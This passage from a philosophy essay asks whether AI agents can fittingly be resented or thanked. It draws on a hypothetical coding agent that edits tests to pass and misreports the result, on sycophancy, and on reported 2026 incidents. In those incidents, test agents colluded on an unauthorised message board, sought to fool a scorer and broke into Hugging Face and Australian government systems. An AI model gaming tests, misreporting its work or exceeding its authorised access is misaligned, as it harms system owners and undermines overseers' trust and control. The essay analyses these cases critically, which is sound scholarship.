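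Others deny that blame has to seek an answer from the wrongdoer. Macnamara discusses Matthew Talbert, who thinks people may blame others simply to affirm their own moral standing, just as they sometimes protest without hoping to convert anyone. Angela Smith holds that blame may seek a response from the rest of the community. For example, when people today blame slaveholders from before the American Civil War, they want others to keep acknowledging those wrongs. Macnamara replies that using blame for other purposes doesn't change its function, just as a stapler used to prop open a door still has the function of fastening papers.

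Even if Talbert and Angela Smith are right, it may still not be fitting to blame the coding agent. Smith thinks that to blame a wrongdoer is to protest a claim implicit in what they did, such as that the victim doesn't matter. A tree falling on your car implies no such claim, and the developer would still have to show that the agent's edit does.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, challenges the exemption from another direction. He imagines a future assistant that gives a user in Amsterdam the Hong Kong start time for a film, so the user misses it. Ordinarily, someone who makes a statement is responsible to the hearer for its truth, and someone who promises to be more careful owes the hearer that extra care. Löhr argues that we can't make sense of talking to chatbots without ascribing such commitments to them, and that passing the commitments to the company doesn't work.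 He concludes that we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

Löhr's argument supports a limited kind of responsibility. The user can reasonably expect the assistant to withdraw the false statement and find the right time, and an assistant that keeps track of its errors can do both without guilt. But resentment involves more than asking for a correction. If the assistant reliably corrects itself, the user gets what Löhr's commitments entitle him to, and he may have no reason to resent it even if it makes a mistake about the next film.

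How long this exemption lasts depends on what uptake requires. A future system might admit fault only when it was at fault, explain whom it had harmed and behave differently afterwards because of the complaint. If that is enough, the exemption could lapse fairly soon. If uptake requires felt guilt, the exemption will last at least until AI systems can feel.

It's much less clear that being unable to take up blame rules out gratitude. Watson begins his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* by observing that we show we regard someone as responsible by embracing or thanking them as well as by resenting them. But someone who receives thanks has no fault to acknowledge, so she needs no capacity for guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers such as Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned whether praise and blame require the same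 capacities. Suppose a woman is so kind that she could not have walked past an injured stranger. The stranger can still thank her, although it would be unfair to blame someone who could not have done better. Similarly, it might be appropriate to thank an agent that can't answer a complaint, provided it helped out of something like goodwill.

### An agent that gives way to anyone

Copilot's apology suggests a second ground for exemption, which is that language models respond to pressure instead of reasons. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company traced part of the problem to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

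In an example from Magnus and colleagues, Google's Gemini wrote a story about a surgeon and described him as a tall, lean man. The user asked why it assumed that the surgeon was a man. Although this was only a question, Gemini replied "You're absolutely right", blamed a subconscious bias and apologised for perpetuating a stereotype. The story may well have been biased, but Gemini's reply is poor evidence of that, since it might have replied the same way if the user had asked why the surgeon was tall.

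Another of their examples is harder to interpret. A user asked a Llama-based chatbot why it wouldn't provide links to its sources. It replied that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, it withdrew both and said that its training data did not include web addresses. It may have changed its answer only because the user pushed back, but the objection was also a good one, so a system that responded to reasons should have changed its answer too.

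Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, offers a way to distinguish failing to use self-control from lacking the capacity for it. He compares two people who both know they have a decisive reason to avoid causing harm but don't want to act on it. One has the capacity for self-control but fails to use it, while the other lacks the capacity. Watson had argued that we can't find a real difference between them. Smith replies that the first person would exercise self-control in many situations close to the actual one and the second would not, so only the first is at fault.

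With people, we have to guess what would have happened in those nearby situations. With a language model, the developer can try them. She could ask the agent a large number of questions about tax rules and then challenge its answers. When an answer is wrong, she shows it the rule that proves this. When an answer is right, she only says that she doesn't believe it. She can then calculate:

responsiveness = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers abandoned

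In an invented example, an agent that corrects 95% of its wrong answers but abandons 90% of its right ones scores 5 points, as does a stubborn agent that corrects 5% and abandons none. An agent that corrects 90% and abandons 10% scores 80, so its changes of mind depend largely on whether it has been shown a good reason. The score would be weak evidence about a topic she hadn't included, because an agent might respond well to reasons about tax rates and badly to reasons for leaving the tests alone.

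Even a low score might not exempt the agent. We don't usually exempt a clerk who tells every manager what that manager wants to hear. We think he is spineless and resent him when his flattery leads someone into a bad decision, because we suppose he could have spoken up. So a tendency to give way exempts an agent only if the agent lacks the capacity to do otherwise. A model that resists baseless objections about arithmetic but gives in on matters of taste seems more like the clerk than like someone who lacks that capacity.

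Sycophancy doesn't explain the invoice case very well either, because nobody was pressing the agent when it edited the tests. Any pressure during training is part of how the agent came to be what it is. If Strawson is right that a causal explanation does not exempt people, explaining the agent's behavior by its training doesn't obviously exempt the agent.

Appealing to the agent's own values raises a related problem. Monti describes research in which the values models express vary erratically with the language and context of a conversation. Some researchers therefore suggest thinking of a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, where the context determines which one appears. When you tell a friend that he has let himself down, you rely on values he had before you spoke. But if an agent endorses honest testing only because the developer's complaint mentioned it, her complaint has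 created the value it appeals to.

Sycophancy is the easiest ground for exemption to remove on purpose. Developers produced much of it by rewarding what users liked. They can instead reward accuracy and resistance to groundless complaints, and measure whether they succeed. The exemption could therefore end for one model or one kind of task, and return after a careless update.

A model's tendency to please people, while it lasts, counts against gratitude as well as resentment. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat suits them hasn't done you a kindness by saying it to you. Similarly, if an agent goes along with whatever a developer wants, she has little reason to thank it for going along with something good. She would have more reason to thank it if she impatiently told it to skip a check, it refused, and the check then caught a serious error, because the refusal would at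 least show that it wasn't just trying to please her.

### Nobody there next week

The developer discovers the altered tests a week later and opens a new session to complain. Whether she is addressing a thread, a virtual instance or a persona, it has no record of the invoices, so it may seem that nobody is left to answer for the edit.

Magnus and colleagues make this part of their case against chatbot apologies. They think moral agents must be able to make plans and sustain long-term relationships. A chatbot's earlier exchanges affect its later replies within a conversation, but when Magnus and colleagues wrote, many chatbots carried nothing over to the next one. Better versions could retain information between conversations, but free ones could not, and users sometimes turned the feature off for privacy. They add that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement need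 not reflect any decision that the apology expressed.

But people can resent those who are no longer there to answer. Suppose a man forges his sister's signature to empty her bank account, and dies the same evening. She can't confront him, and her resentment may do her no good, but it fits what he did. If the coding agent's edit showed real disregard for the developer, the end of the session would not change that. The developer could have found the edit while the session was still open and confronted the same agent at once. The lack of continuity is a good reason not to expect an answer next week, but it doesn't show that resenting the edit was unfitting.

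Continuity matters for promises and trust. A friend's apology is valuable partly because he will still be around when he is next tempted to let you down. Memory gives AI systems some of this continuity. Suppose an AI agent's memory file contains the line "On 3 March I changed the expected figures in two tests and reported that they passed." The agent reads the file at the start of next week's session, apologises and leaves the tests alone.

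Now suppose she copies the file to a model from another company. That model may apologise just as sincerely for edits it never made. She could also insert a false confession, and the original agent would probably take responsibility for something it hadn't done. An agent can learn from the file what to answer for, but having the file doesn't make it the agent that did those things. By contrast, a woman with amnesia who reads about her own cruelty in an old diary can ask whether she is still that sort of person, and try to change if she is.

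The agent's nearest equivalent is the disposition that led it to edit the tests. That disposition recurs with the model's usual persona, so the persona may be the same in the respect that matters for attributability, even though it doesn't remember what it did. A system that kept a record of its actions and used it to change the disposition would answer most of the objection. This ground for exemption is therefore temporary, and memory has already weakened it.

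It gives almost no reason to rule out gratitude. People remain grateful to teachers who have died, and to strangers who pulled them out of a river and left without giving their names.

### An agent that feels nothing

Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed in 2006 that people also take a *phenomenal stance*, in which they see something as a subject of experience. They connected moral concern to this stance rather than the intentional one. A chess player who thinks only about her opponent's plans takes the intentional stance toward him. If she notices that he is in pain and offers to stop the clock, she also takes the phenomenal stance. Their proposal fits Dennett's view that predicting something from its aims involves no moral commitment, and it adds an explanation of where moral concern comes from.

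If the coding agent feels nothing, there is no experience for the developer to be concerned about. But the ability to feel does not by itself make something a fit target of resentment, since the fox in the henhouse can suffer and the farmer still has no grievance against it. Anyone who exempts the agent from resentment because it feels nothing has to show that a fit target must be able to feel.

Shoemaker's earlier account of blame gives a reason to exempt language models from resentment. As Macnamara explains, he thought that people who blame someone invite that person to feel what they feel, in the way they feel it. Accepting the invitation takes empathy. A psychopath may have feelings of his own but be unable to share his victim's, and a system with no feelings could not share anyone's. Macnamara similarly distinguishes coolly noting that someone has broken a moral rule from minding that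 they have. On these views, an agent that feels nothing could register the complaint but could not care about it.

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that functionally sophisticated AI systems might be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they are not conscious, and that they would then also be appropriate objects of moral concern. This reverses the order that Robbins and Jack suggest, since we could ask whether a system can take part in loving relationships before asking whether it has experiences. Antill is mainly concerned with future systems, though he thinks his conclusion also matters for debates about current ones.

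His example of love doesn't settle whether resentment can be appropriate. People can love a newborn who has never shown anyone goodwill, and Strawson counted only some kinds of love as reactive. Even if reactive love toward a non-conscious system could be appropriate, resentment would be appropriate only if the system could show disregard.

Suppose you discover that a colleague has never had any conscious experiences. He keeps his promises and notices when you are overworked, but he once lied about you to get a promotion. You might stop resenting the lie immediately, as if you had found out that he was a machine. Or you might think that he knew the lie would harm you, gave that no weight, and is as much to blame as ever. People who respond differently disagree about whether having regard for someone requires only giving weight to their interests when you act, or also feeling something for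 them.

Tollon's definition of regard mentions only weighing interests and taking them into account, which doesn't in itself require experience. If his definition is right, a lack of feeling exempts an agent from resentment only if the agent can't weigh interests without feeling. Psychopaths provide some evidence for this link in humans, because their lack of empathy seems to affect how they treat others. But engineers might build a system that gives weight to people's interests without feeling anything.

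If experience requires a living body, software will always be exempt from resentment on the ground that it lacks experience. If experience depends on how a system is organised, a model could lose this exemption without anyone noticing, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them. Tollon assumes only that no AI systems are conscious yet, and leaves open whether they ever could be.

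The disagreement about regard also affects gratitude. If goodwill only requires giving weight to someone's interests, an agent that feels nothing could still show it, and it would be fitting for the developer to thank it. If goodwill also requires warmth, her thanks would be misplaced. Either way, she would find it hard to return the favour, because the agent could not enjoy anything she gave it.

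## Responding to AI agents that are predictable by their goals but not fit to be blamed

People have already had to respond to AI agents that did far more serious harm than spoiling invoices, whichever ground for exempting such agents is right. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators explained the attack by the agents' goals and beliefs. OpenAI then contained the agents and changed how it trains its models, while senators and journalists demanded answers from OpenAI.

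### What the agents were trying to find out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

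The agents' attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym tasks that no agent could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks soon had the right flags anyway, and OpenAI's scoring would have passed them if they had submitted these. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

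Dennett thought false beliefs need a special history, and this one has it. The agents understood what the paper said, and their only mistake was to assume that OpenAI had followed it. Someone who knew only that training had rewarded high scores would have expected the agents to hand in the flags on the first day.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems label the motives, often more than one per agent, of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. The systems labelled 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and found that the labelling system often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The figures may therefore make the agents look more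 purposeful than they were.

A change in one agent's behaviour is more informative. It had been coordinating much of the work on the message board, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as expected if it cared about the attack only as a means. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

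A desire to pass the test does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent, which still had a very large budget, worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance, but then agreed to do it, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." To predict this, we have to assume the agents also want to help the group, or turn to the design stance.

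OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which models learned to work together. It also reports that similar cheating became more common during an earlier training run that reinforced it. OpenAI later found that repeating the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The agents' false belief explains why they went to Hugging Face, and their training helps explain why they persisted in cheating. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover both by asking how an agent reasoned and whether it would have done worse, and then looking for the causes in its training.

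### An excuse that did not hold up

The first public accounts sounded like the excuses Strawson describes. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had denied that the models had any malicious intent, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If a person had done the damage, both remarks would be reasons to resent that person less.

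The August reports weakened this excuse. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server, but such hesitations rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

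Notes like these would be used as evidence against a human burglar in court. But although the agents had lost the excuse, OpenAI did not treat them as wrongdoers who owed anyone an answer. Its whole response belongs to the objective stance. It quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also extended its monitoring and began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

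These measures show that people can ascribe beliefs and desires to AI agents in great detail, including awareness of wrongdoing, and still treat them entirely as something to control. Dennett's tiger hunter did the same, but one could suspect him of not taking the tiger's mind very seriously. It is harder to suspect this of investigators who spend six days reconstructing agents' reasons. The measures don't prove that the agents are exempt from resentment, because a company has to contain a dangerous system whether or not anyone could rightly resent it, and society locks up dangerous people whom it also blames.

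### Demands for an answer

Questions about who should have acted differently went to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. It said the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not known about the message board or grasped how much the agents were communicating.

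On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter that asked 16 detailed questions and called its continued testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes his charge that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. That is an accusation about the company's quality of will. If OpenAI could show that nobody with the power to stop the tests understood the danger, it would be at least partly excused, though people could still blame it for not finding out. According to MeriTalk, METR's investigation did not establish when OpenAI knew. A second senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal agencies information about its models' safety. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question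 OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a spokesman replied by pointing to the company's investigation and published report.

In June 2026, a model that OpenAI was training and testing internally was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it took unauthorised steps and reached non-public parts of a government system. Its goal of finding the figures again explains what it did. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

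OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he began with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

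The committee also asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he conceded was a mistake. He also said the company now reports incidents before it fully understands them, and had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. His response is much closer to uptake than a chatbot's apology for whatever the user complains about. He called the breach accidental but offered no excuse for the delay, and the committee can check whether the next report arrives on time.

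The apology may also have served a business interest, but people don't stop blaming a man just because he apologises partly to keep his job. They doubt his sincerity, and may also blame him for being insincere.

### What a company has that an agent may lack

OpenAI is also easy to predict from its goals. Someone who assumed that it wanted to regain Australians' trust could have predicted the apology. If this predictability does not exempt a company from blame, the coding agent must be exempt for some other reason.

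The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organisation can be an agent with its own beliefs and aims, which need not match those of most of its members. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to restart a test. They agree that it should restart only if a fault has been fixed and the monitoring is good enough, but they disagree about the facts:

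| | Fault fixed? | Monitoring good enough? | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each question and act on the results, it restarts the test even though two of its three managers think it should not. Predicting the company requires knowing what it has concluded under its rule. Blaming only the manager who favoured a restart would miss most of what went wrong.

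List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible, whether it is an individual or an organisation. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge its options in moral terms, and have enough control to choose between them. OpenAI meets all three fairly easily. It could have stopped the tests or told Australia sooner, its staff could see why that mattered, and its procedures gave some of them the authority to do either.

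The agents that attacked Hugging Face come uncomfortably close to meeting the same conditions. Their choice mattered morally. Many of them described the attack as outside their task, some called it unethical, and some declined to join. They may not have understood the words they wrote, but that would be hard to show from their behaviour alone. Control is the more doubtful condition. The agent that dropped its objection when it read "GO" seems to have followed an instruction that another agent had no authority to give. A person might also give in under pressure, and we would still blame him if we thought he could have resisted.

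A company can also answer for what it did. It keeps records, can pay compensation, and remains the same company after the staff responsible have left. By contrast, all the agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped running by the early hours of July 12. A company can also change its decision-making rules in response to a complaint. OpenAI, for example, can adopt a policy of reporting breaches early without any retraining. A coding agent can write itself a note about leaving tests alone, but the vendor decides what its next version will be like.

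However, a company does not feel guilt, so if uptake requires felt guilt, we should exempt companies along with software. One reply is that a company's members can feel guilt on its behalf, as Kwon may have done in Sydney. This would distinguish a company from a single AI agent, which has no members, but it would not help the case for blaming the group on the message board, whose members were themselves AI agents. Like an organisation, that group divided up the work, assigned tasks and allowed vetoes. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and some agents ignored requests to pause. Even if the group briefly had aims of its own, there was no lasting organisation that could answer for them.

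The company also answers for its own conduct, not on the agents' behalf. Kwon apologised for how OpenAI had handled the matter, which would make sense even if no AI agent could ever be at fault. Similarly, the developer can blame her vendor for rewarding the agent when it passed tests without checking how it passed them, if the vendor knew or should have known what this would lead to. If the vendor took every reasonable precaution, she may have been harmed even though no one wronged her.

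### Predicting it while staying detached

The developer could deal with her coding agent as OpenAI dealt with its own, by taking the intentional stance within the objective stance. She can work out what it wants, test her answer, make the test file read-only and replace the agent if it keeps getting around the restriction. She can also offer it an easier route to its goal, such as permission to report that a repair has failed. She can't resent, thank or forgive the agent, though she can use the language of those attitudes if it might improve the agent's work.

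This combination is harder to maintain when the agent argues back. Suppose it reports that one of the "right answers" in the test file is wrong because the tax rate changed in April, and she checks and finds that the agent is right. Strawson thought that a detached person can only pretend to reason with someone, but the agent's argument has changed her mind. She can still say that she judged only the argument, as she would if she had read it in an unsigned note. That becomes less convincing if they correct each other for an hour and she starts to rely on the agent's judgement about which objections are worth raising.

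Detachment can also make a user miss a change in the agent. If she treats every apology as output to manage, she might never notice if a later version could answer a complaint sincerely. She would have to look for this deliberately, for example by checking whether the agent refuses to apologise for things it hasn't done. Detachment is still the safest default for present coding agents, because it lets her make the predictions she needs without relying on a will the agent may not have.

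### A stance in between

In *Rage Against the Machine*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes reactions that fit neither of Strawson's stances. Williams is incensed when a supermarket checkout locks up and seems to question their honesty, and they feel manipulated by LinkedIn's notifications. ChatGPT's ability to sound true disturbs them much as a con artist would. Williams thinks these feelings respond to patterns of value that the machines express, so they involve more than managing a device. But the machines can't reason with us or help shape the norms we share, so the feelings don't confer responsibility as resentment of a person does. Williams therefore suggests a third stance, which allows appraisal and some personal involvement without granting machines full responsibility or moral standing.

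Under this stance, the developer could find the coding agent's false report shabby and be fond of the agent's patience with dull jobs. She could let these feelings affect which agent she uses, but she could not treat the agent as owing her an explanation or regard its apology as settling anything between them.

It is hard to say what the feelings in this stance are about. Williams says machines can communicate good or ill will even if they have none. If the developer feels manipulated because she thinks the agent meant to use her, she has ascribed ill will to it and is already close to resentment. If she only dislikes its pattern of behavior, her feeling is more like distaste for a cynical novel, and Strawson's objective stance already allows for repulsion. Some of the feeling may also be directed at the people who made the machine. Williams thinks this is partly true of LinkedIn, but less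 so of ChatGPT, whose creators do not directly determine what it writes.

Williams's reason for stopping short of the participant stance will also weaken if agents begin to dispute norms with the people they work for and keep to what they agree. On the message board, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, raised an ethical concern about doing so and asked the others to consent or veto. Another rejected the plan. They were disputing a norm, but only with one another.

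### Half-suspended resentment

Parents start to scold a child before she is fully responsible. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, draws attention to Strawson's remarks about a "half-suspension" of reactive attitudes, which readers often overlook because he contrasts the two stances so sharply elsewhere. His examples are a parent, who engages more fully as the child grows up, and a psychoanalyst, who suspends ordinary moral reactions to make the suspension unnecessary. Carty notes that the analyst's detachment is more localised, because the patient must also count as a responsible agent who can work on his own behaviour.

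Carty answers Shawn Wang's objection to the view that people are responsible because reactive attitudes toward them are appropriate. Wang argues that responsibility comes in finer degrees than our emotions do. If Heru and Henry both steal from Ann, and Heru is very slightly less morally competent, then Heru is slightly less responsible, but Ann cannot resent him by exactly that much less. Carty replies that emotions are fine-grained enough, and his main illustration is how children gradually become responsible.

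If the developer treated her agent like this, she could be mildly annoyed with it, and more annoyed by failings it can correct. She might hold it to its word about tax rules, where it changes its position only in response to good arguments, while treating its handling of tests as a quirk to manage. The analyst's localised detachment is a better model for this than the parent's. She would have to avoid full resentment without treating the agent purely as a device.

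However, half-suspension makes sense as part of a process. A parent's scolding is partly a rehearsal for the child's later relationships, but a coding agent does not grow up through its dealings with the developer. It may start next week with no memory of her annoyance, and an update may make its behaviour worse. Her complaints could reach a later version as training data, but this might teach it to placate people instead of doing honest work. OpenAI is trying to make its models stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions, and this aim resembles that of an upbringing. But OpenAI uses rewards rather than reproaches, so its training gives users no reason to start reproaching the models.

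Carty may be right about emotions in general, but people can adjust their feelings toward a child because they know what children are like and watch that child every day. The developer has little idea where her agent falls on the scale from device to colleague. It may not fit anywhere on that scale, since it can explain tax law better than most adults and then falsify a test, which a conscientious ten-year-old wouldn't do.

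### Engagement as make-believe

She could instead scold and thank the agent as part of a game. Mallory uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, in which a real object serves as a prop that determines what players are to imagine. If children agree that the carpet is lava, the carpet's edges set where it is safe to stand. Mallory thinks we treat a chatbot's words this way, as meaningful in the game although they are literally meaningless. The pretence can still teach us about the world, as it does with Orion's belt.

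Mallory mainly argues against the view that people who treat chatbots as agents are deluded. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of powerful delusion. Mallory replies that she could rationally imagine that the program was an intelligent agent while believing that it was not, though it would be irrational for her both to believe and not to believe that it was one. Veit and Browning, who discuss social robots as "interactive depictions", also allow that people can engage with them without being confused.

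Mallory's account is about meaning, but one can extend it to blame. The developer may tell the agent that she is disappointed and accept its apology, as long as she does so within the game of make-believe. She should not let the game affect decisions that depend on what is true. For example, she should not keep using a bad agent out of loyalty, consider the matter closed because the agent apologized, or excuse the vendor because she has already reprimanded the agent.

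Make-believe fits the developer's anger better than it fits her predictions. She uses the claim that the agent wants the tests to pass to predict what it will do next, so she isn't pretending. The messages between OpenAI's agents raise a similar problem for Mallory's account of meaning. The agents asked one another for help, took on assignments and changed course when they read "GO", before any person had read those messages and imagined anything about them. Mallory could reply that the messages worked as signals without having linguistic meaning. He also limits his claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote in 2023, and allows that it might not apply to later systems.

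People also have to know that they are pretending. The participants who gave up money to punish a cheating computer had time to reflect only afterwards, and they were probably not pretending when they paid. The pretence is harder still to maintain when the harm is real. Unlike a theatre audience after a stage murder, the developer has to repair the damage by correcting the invoices and explaining them to her customers.
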